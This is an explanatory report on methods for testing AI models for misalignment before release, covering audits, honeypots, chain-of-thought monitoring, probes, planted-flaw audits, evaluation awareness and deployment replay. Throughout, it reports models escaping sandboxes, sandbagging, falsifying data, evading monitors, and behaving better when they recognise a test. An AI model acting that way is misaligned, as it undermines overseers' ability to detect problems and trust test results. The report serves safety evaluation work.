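Testers can rerun a finished suite on each new checkpoint in parallel, so building the test settings is the slow part. They also tend to build settings for failures they already know about. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to test whether agents contact one another without permission. Its published measures still don't cover contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding session, although staff had noticed such contact during internal testing.

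### Automated audits

An automated audit uses one model to test another, so it can cover many more situations than people could script. It usually works like this:

1. A researcher gives an auditor model a short brief, for example to find out whether an agent will hide a failed backup from its manager.
2. The auditor writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target calls.
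3. The auditor adapts to what the target does, over many turns.
4. A grader model scores the transcript on a list of behaviours, and people read a sample.

Anthropic calls its version, which consists of thousands of simulated scenarios, the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model to date. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

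Scores for individual behaviours are more useful for a release decision than the total score. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe claims of authorization it couldn't verify, but it ignored explicit constraints less often. A model with a good total can also do poorly on other tests. When Anthropic tested coding and computer use without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

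Audits are good at finding behaviour that nobody thought to script a test for, but they have missed important cases. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models went beyond their test environments. One partner caught Fable 5.1 using a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The partner investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated this case as low severity, but the incidents as a whole led it to raise its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", even though Mythos 5.1 had scored better than Mythos 5 on the audit.

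Anthropic also reports thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents. It has since added measures of sandbox escape and, for Opus 5.5, longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

The grader is another source of error. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. There is a little evidence of such a bias, as Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the whole assessment, which may catch omissions, but that reviewer is from the same model family too.

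Outside evaluators can help if they study alignment. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 names METR among those who tested the model before release. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and studied how much the model could speed up AI research, but it did not assess the model's alignment.

### Honeypot tests

A honeypot test offers the model a shortcut that has to be useful enough to tempt it and clearly out of bounds. OpenAI built one from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The testers chose the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where the model could reach it only through a deliberate and fairly difficult attack. They recorded whether the model kept working on its assigned problem, gave up, or attacked the infrastructure.

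Taking the bait shows that a model will break the rule under those conditions, but declining it shows much less. OpenAI points out, for example, that Astra's clean record covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Users will not always give such clear instructions. UK AISI could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected its behavior.

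Some misconduct is rare even when there is a temptation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would usually have missed this. Apollo used 100 runs for Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

Apollo had three days to test Astra across six environments, with fast access and a visible chain of thought on two of them. It concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the testing time was short and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

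### Checks for deliberate underperformance

A model that does badly on purpose, or sandbags, could score below a capability threshold that it should have crossed. It could also do poor safety research while appearing to help. Evaluators therefore review transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model held back. They can also compare its scores with other versions' scores and with its own results on similar tasks.

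*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes a check in which Anthropic used 1,000 sampled transcripts. Anthropic saw few signs of sandbagging in its tests of Mythos 5.1 and none in its monitoring of internal use. UK AISI had Astra assist with safety research inside a simulated AI company and found no sabotage.

These results are reassuring only if reviewers would recognise sandbagging when it happened. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI did not find that Astra underperforms without being told to, but since the model can underperform undetected, a transcript review that finds no sandbagging can't rule it out.

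Further training gives stronger evidence. If engineers reward a model for success at a task and its score jumps after very little practice, it probably had the skill already. This takes longer than reading transcripts, and it can fail if the model resists the training or the engineers lack good examples of success.

### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a motive that the action alone would not. In a typical check, a second model reads the chain of thought, flags passages that suggest deception or a plan to exceed permissions, and sends the worst cases to human reviewers.

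OpenAI measures how well such monitors work on tasks where it already knows what the monitor should find. In some tasks, it plants a hint and checks whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the model's answer. Other tasks have so few valid solutions that OpenAI knows which steps the model must have taken. In a third kind, it can verify the outcome separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. OpenAI scores a monitor on both the share of real cases it catches and the share of innocent runs it clears. If we multiply the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent runs.

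GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, Sol. At most reasoning lengths, monitors did worse on Astra whether they read only the chain of thought or also saw its actions. In ordinary tests, which did not encourage Astra to hide anything, its reasoning tended to be shorter and more often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned for longer. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this to flaws in the tests.

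Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request may also be able to write reasoning that misleads a monitor.

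OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that models of Astra's class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. But the overview cites UK AISI tests suggesting that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as before without written reasoning.

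OpenAI released Astra despite this decline because Astra committed fewer violations than Sol in alignment tests. The two findings are partly linked, because OpenAI judged misconduct from the chain of thought when it replayed past coding tasks. It counted about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. If the monitor were only half as likely to catch Astra's misconduct, the count would have halved even if both models behaved the same. Detection seems unlikely to have fallen that much for acts that leave clear traces, such as deleting data, but weaker detection could explain some of the apparent improvement.

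OpenAI has pledged not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't judge a model against it. Anthropic sees a similar trend. It rates Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

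A clean chain of thought therefore supports only the claim that the model did not write down a bad reason. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the same objection to Anthropic's assessment, since monitors miss any reasoning that never appears in the text. However, this check adds little delay, because developers can run it during all their other tests and keep running it after release. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use this way, including during training.

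### White-box methods

White-box methods examine the numbers a model computes as it works, called activations, so they can sometimes pick up what the text leaves out. Researchers mainly use them in three ways:

- **Probes.** They collect activations from cases they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. They then apply the classifier to new transcripts.
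- **Internal features.** They use software to break activations down into recurring patterns, work out what each pattern seems to represent, and check which ones are active when the model misbehaves.
- **Steering.** They strengthen or suppress a pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This helps to show whether the pattern causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

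For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined activations from a large number of training transcripts and studied the internal representations behind destructive actions. It also examined the model's internals in a case where the model had covered up a way around its permissions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes knowingly made things up and sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, both of which are easy to miss when reading only the transcripts.

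A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect, and it may instead have learned an incidental feature of the training examples, such as their topic. Researchers can also mislabel a pattern inside the model, or overlook the one that matters. Steering can disrupt other abilities, so a change in behaviour doesn't always have the obvious explanation. White-box evidence is therefore more useful for confirming or explaining a suspicion than for showing that a model has no hidden aims.

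A ready-made probe adds little time to a test. Tracing the cause of a single strange action can take researchers much longer, and it requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have. METR, for example, worked through the API.

### Review of training data and rewards

Developers can also check whether training caused a bad behaviour. Reviewers sample training episodes, search them for cheating or lying, and check what the model was rewarded for. If it was rewarded for the wrong behaviour, they look for other tasks with the same fault and test whether the behaviour has spread.

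A review of this kind found that some computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks it had not trained on. Anthropic audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs. Later models will benefit, but the correction doesn't undo what Mythos 5.1 had already learned, so decision-makers at a gate would need a separate test of whether the released model still guesses credentials.

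The review can support the claim that training didn't openly reward a certain kind of misconduct, but it can't establish what the model learned, since a model may pick up an unwanted habit from rewards that look correct. Reviewers also depend on automated screening because there are too many training episodes to read. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Anthropic model, but that rate includes only cheating the screening recognised.

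Reviewers can do much of this work while the model trains. If they find a faulty reward late, though, the developer may have to choose between releasing the model with a known weakness and spending weeks retraining it.

### Planted flaws: how to test the checks

The sensitivity of most of these checks, meaning the share of real problems they would find, is unknown. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training a flaw into a model and testing whether auditors who haven't been told what the flaw is can find it.

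In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective. Many developers train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases of such reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their errors.

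Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and examining internal features. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. Four teams and one objective are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the result suggests that outside auditors may miss a great deal if they can only query a model.

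Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that an agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widens the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An auditing agent did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, so a white-box method that scores well in the laboratory won't necessarily improve an audit. How researchers planted the behaviour also made a large difference. Behaviours planted by training on invented documents were easier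 to find than those planted by training on examples of the behaviour, and training a model not to disclose its behaviour made the audit harder still.

A decision-maker needs to know an audit's sensitivity to judge how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Heron, the invented coding agent, has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 42% of hidden objectives and comes back clean, the remaining chance is (0.10 × 0.58) ÷ (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90), or about 6%. It would be about 9% with a sensitivity of 13%, and about 1% with a sensitivity of 90%.

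Researchers can test monitors similarly by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitor detects it. OpenAI had Astra attempt hidden sabotage in a replica of OpenAI's systems. A monitor designed for that setting, with access to both the reasoning and the actions, caught almost all of it. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which alerts the security team. A gate should therefore rely on the measured sensitivity of the monitor the developer will use.

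A planted flaw may differ from one that develops naturally. It could be easier to find because researchers defined it clearly, or harder because they trained the model to hide it. In its August risk report, Anthropic gives exercises with planted flaws slightly less weight than the alignment assessment.

### Can tests of a model show how a deployed system behaves?

Even a sensitive test of a model may not predict how a product built on it behaves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around the model (such as its instructions, memory and tools), and C is the context (including the users, their tasks and how closely anyone supervises the system).

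They imagine two medical products built on the same model, M. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The products behave differently, but nobody could tell them apart by testing M alone. A developer can infer B from M only if S and C are fixed or make no difference, and neither is usually true.

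Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with two studies. In one, trained coders examined 11 evaluation benchmarks, later extended to 16, and found that none scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it. This is weak evidence about the tests developers use at gates, because most of the benchmarks are academic tests of chat answers. The other study compared three models under four kinds of scaffolding. An instruction to help users verify answers raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only 180 transcripts, about 15 for each combination of model and scaffolding.

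OpenAI's own results from September 2026 offer a stronger test. The company tested its models on office work on a computer, with and without a policy that told them when to get the user's approval. The table gives the share of runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
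| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half but hardly changed Astra's. Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it, so testing the models without the policy would have ranked those two in the wrong order for users who have it. Astra came out best in both conditions, so the ranking held where the difference between models was large.

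Claude Fable 5.1 is a clearer case of how testing a new model alone can miss weaknesses in the product that users get. When its safety classifiers detect a sensitive topic, the product hands the request to an older model. Anthropic tested the product against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one set of coding tests, 9.26% of the attacks succeeded. The older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 95% of the requests, and none of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have suggested near-perfect resistance. With an additional filter against prompt injection, the product's rate fell to 2.05%.

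Safeguards can make a product look less aligned than its underlying model. In Anthropic's automated audit, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks to older models scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

The argument is therefore right about exact rates of misconduct. Model tests are still useful because they can reveal a dangerous tendency early and identify large differences between models. A developer can also test a model under many kinds of scaffolding and report the worst result, which gives a rough range for products nobody has built yet. Anthropic varies the scaffolding and instructions in its tests, but it focuses on the model rather than on products such as Claude Code. Before giving the 300 engineers access to Heron, its developer would still have to test it with the instructions, permissions and monitor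 that will be in place, and retest it if any of these changes substantially.

### The checks compared

Few developers publish how long each check takes, so some of the entries on time are estimates based on the work involved.

| Check | Question it answers | Known misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted suite | How often does the model misbehave in these situations? | Situations nobody scripted; Astra's failure rate went from 0% to 19% with a different kind of barrier | Quick to rerun; new settings take longer to build |
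| Automated audit | What goes wrong across a wide range of simulated situations? | Very long tasks, groups of agents, and errors that the grader shares with the model | Thousands of scenarios per model, plus human review |
| Honeypot test | Does the model take a forbidden shortcut when one is available? | Other temptations, rare failures, and models that suspect a test | Apollo had three days for six environments |
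| Check for underperformance | Is the model hiding what it can do? | Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to | Transcript review is fairly quick; extra training takes longer |
| Reading the chain of thought | Did the model write down a bad reason for its actions? | Reasoning that the model leaves out; detection was weaker for Astra than for Sol | Runs alongside other tests and continues after release |
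| White-box methods | Do the model's internal workings suggest something it has not written? | Patterns that researchers mislabel or never look for | Ready-made probes are quick; investigating one case is slow |
| Review of training data and rewards | Did training reward misconduct? | Habits learned from rewards that look correct | Mostly during training; a late discovery may mean retraining |
| Planted-flaw audit | Would the auditors find a hidden flaw? | Natural flaws that differ from the planted ones | Researchers have to train the flawed models in advance |
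| Test of the full product | How does the model behave with its real instructions, tools and safeguards? | Users and uses that the test does not include | Repeated for each configuration and each major change |

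## Do the tests still work when the model recognises them?

A test helps decide whether to release a model only if the model would behave in much the same way during ordinary use, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Suppose Heron, the invented coding agent, breaks a rule in 2% of the situations it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of its tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%. Engineers using it for real work will see a rate of about 2%, five times as high. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.4% more precisely.

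A gate can make this worse. If the developer retrains Heron after every failure and releases the first checkpoint that passes, that checkpoint may be better at spotting tests rather than better behaved. The gate may also hold back a model that would have behaved well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it can tell that its actions there have no consequences.

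### Three ways to measure recognition

Researchers can read what the model writes, ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, or examine the model's activations.

The simplest way to detect recognition is to search the model's reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. This misses any recognition the model doesn't write down, but the remarks alone can be common enough to spoil an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment verdict on a frontier model because such remarks were so common.

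In transcript classification, researchers show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. Because the question tells the model what to look for, Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. They also assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

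Anthropic uses probes and an "activation verbalizer", which turns a model's internal activations into short plain-language descriptions, to detect when the model recognises a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its probe was somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

The results can vary greatly with the method used. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied one classification measure and two measures of written reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the table, "reward hacking" means cheating to get a good score.

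| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning states that its alignment is under evaluation | Reasoning mentions oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 could identify practically every test when asked, but in the reward-hacking tests it rarely wrote that its alignment was being evaluated. Asking it to classify tests measures whether it can recognise them, while its reasoning shows whether it did so during the task and wrote that down. It classified tests largely by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which a model can overlook while working on the task.

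A model's statements about being tested are also a poor guide to what happens inside it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the prompts that the probe rated as test-like were mostly different from those that led the model to mention a test. A developer therefore can't use how often a model mentions a test to estimate how often it recognises one silently.

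Smaller design choices also affect the results. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model can understate another's ability. The choice of model used to write the "real" conversations in the comparison can also change which model appears most aware, because every model they tried rated Claude's transcripts as more lifelike than those of GPT or Gemini models.

### What the published rates count

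Anthropic's figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview came from the verbalizer, after the company had removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. The figure depends on whether one counts turns, conversations or full investigations, which can each contain several separate conversations. In the audit, 7.6% of the model's individual turns showed awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Some awareness that the model did not put into words appeared in 28.7% of conversations. It also appeared in most full investigations, partly because some ended with a debrief that discussed testing more openly.

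Anthropic also ran the method on 465 sessions of internal coding work and found silent awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%), so the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in real work with higher stakes.

For its later models, Anthropic uses a stricter measure than the one behind the 29%, counting an audit transcript only if internal evidence connects the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 met this condition in November, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. We can't treat the 29% and these later figures as a single trend. The rise from 32% to 43% is a more meaningful comparison, and it is more worrying than a rise in mere suspicion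 would be. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Other models show the same tendency. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation much more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

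### How many clean runs still count?

Suppose Heron behaves well in 10,000 test runs, and its developer finds that it recognised 2,900 of them as tests. The other 7,100 are evidence of how Heron acts when it takes a situation to be real.

That number depends on how accurately the method detects recognised runs. If it catches half of them, Heron actually recognised 5,800 runs, leaving only 4,200 that it did not.

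It also matters which runs Heron recognised. Suppose 1,000 of the runs gave it a chance to do serious damage, and it recognised 900 of these along with 2,000 ordinary runs. That still leaves 7,100 informative runs, but only 100 of them test the behaviour that the gate is most meant to catch.

This kind of concentration is realistic. Anthropic found especially high rates of silent awareness when Claude Mythos Preview faced a shutdown, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or found evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Its alignment scores on these scenarios did not obviously differ from its scores elsewhere, which is mildly reassuring. A developer should still report recognition separately for each type of scenario, because an average can hide high rates in some of them.

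Discarding every run in which Heron recognised the test may be too strict, though. If Heron behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, all 10,000 runs count. To find out, researchers have to alter the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic has done this with several models by steering. The procedure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview went roughly as follows:

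1. Researchers generated pairs of similar prompts. In one of each pair an agent recognises a test, and in the other it doesn't.
2. They recorded the model's activations on both and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gives a direction that should represent recognition.
3. They pushed the model's activations away from that direction while it went through the automated audit.
4. They repeated the audit with directions taken from unrelated sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, to see how much any interference would change the results.

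They also tried directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for acting differently when observed. With each of the three directions, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without interference.

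*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary on the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests increased deception and important omissions slightly more than it had in earlier models. In some transcripts, the model made up data or claimed to be human. In another case, it failed to find real security flaws in a codebase and inserted fake ones. Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty may depend on circumstances that resemble a test. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of the assessment, and its review noted that staff would have preferred more time to explain these results.

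The experiments are good evidence that recognition, or something closely tied to it inside the model, causes some of the good behaviour seen in tests. They don't show how often the model will misbehave in real use. Anthropic suppressed recognition about as strongly as it could without making the model's output degenerate, so some recognition probably survived. The direction it suppressed may also carry related ideas, such as general caution, in which case the rise in misbehaviour would overstate the effect of recognition. The scenarios were also artificial, so they couldn't present the temptations of real work. A sharp rise in misbehaviour under suppression would be a strong reason to distrust a clean test record, but a small rise would be a weaker reason to trust one, especially for rare and severe failures, which barely affect an average score.

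### Telling the model about the test

An easier experiment is to increase the model's awareness by announcing the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a honeypot test by adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

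The author spent a couple of days on this, calls it very tentative, and chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work. But another comparison supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it a coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the newer model would have done better at a gate based on the honeypots partly because it was better at recognising them.

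OpenAI's evidence points in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November. The study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real sessions.

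The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a warning can look like such an instruction. These are correlations, based on six models and a rough matching of tests to real cases. Still, they show why a developer can't subtract a fixed amount for evaluation awareness from every score, since the correction may have to raise the score on one test and lower it on another.

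### More realistic scenarios

The most direct remedy is to remove the cues that let the model recognise a test. Testers can base scenarios on real repositories and user requests, write less tidy instructions, and avoid obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. They can then run a classifier on the scenarios and rebuild those it most easily identifies as tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its score, so readers can judge how much weight the score deserves.

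Testers have to redo this work as models improve. OpenAI says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. The most important scenarios are also the hardest to disguise. An agent rarely encounters unguarded credentials, a threat of shutdown and an absent supervisor all at once, so a test of catastrophic behaviour that combines them may look suspicious however carefully testers build it.

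### Deployment replay

Testers can avoid much of this by starting from real conversations. In its version of deployment replay, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model answer instead. Automated graders count several kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how often each will occur after release. OpenAI can later check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

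Williams and colleagues tested replay on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across the releases, they compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%).

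The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages might be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Replay was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. Replay is therefore more useful for spotting a change than for setting a precise limit.

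Replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A release gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model based on that forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real product, which OpenAI expects to be able to reduce.

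Replay was much harder to recognise than ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that its predecessor began, and it could recognise the replay from the change of style. GPT-5.2 is also several generations old.

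Replay is harder for agents because their work depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on the live systems would defeat the purpose of testing it first. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it access to the original session, the code as it stood then and a database of past responses. They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

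A stronger model may notice more than GPT-5.4 did. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal a replay even when the conversation is real. Developers therefore need to repeat the recognition test with each new model rather than rely on an older model's reassuring result.

Replay also covers only what past users asked. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Old conversations don't contain the longer tasks and wider access that people may give a more capable model. The graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which was harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor.

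Outside evaluators usually lack access to recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use forecasts from public data as a rough check on a developer's claims, but they would be weak evidence for a close decision.

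### Observation during limited use

The remaining option is to watch the model do real work for a limited group of users. Anthropic found a 0.3% rate of silent awareness in internal coding sessions, which suggests that the model mostly recognises such work as real. Monitors can record behaviour under the actual instructions, tools and permissions, and nobody has to invent a convincing scenario.

However, real work rarely offers an opportunity for serious sabotage, so a month without incident among 300 engineers shows little about how Heron would respond to such an opportunity. Any harm Heron caused during the observation would also be real, so the developer needs some alignment evidence before it begins. That evidence has to come from honeypots and replay, even if the model recognises some of these tests.

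## How many trials would it take to rule out a rare failure?

Even if Heron, the invented coding agent, recognised none of its tests and passed them all, it could still have a fault that appears once in 50,000 tasks, which a test of a few thousand runs would probably miss. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

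Suppose Heron fails in a share p of its tasks and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

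(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Heron's true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The bound only means that if the rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would produce no failures.

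For a widely used model, the bound can still allow many failures. After 10,000 clean runs, it is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day if users give the model 10 million tasks a day. To claim a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean runs, and a model at that limit would still fail about ten times a day. If one run in the test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 4.7 million runs.

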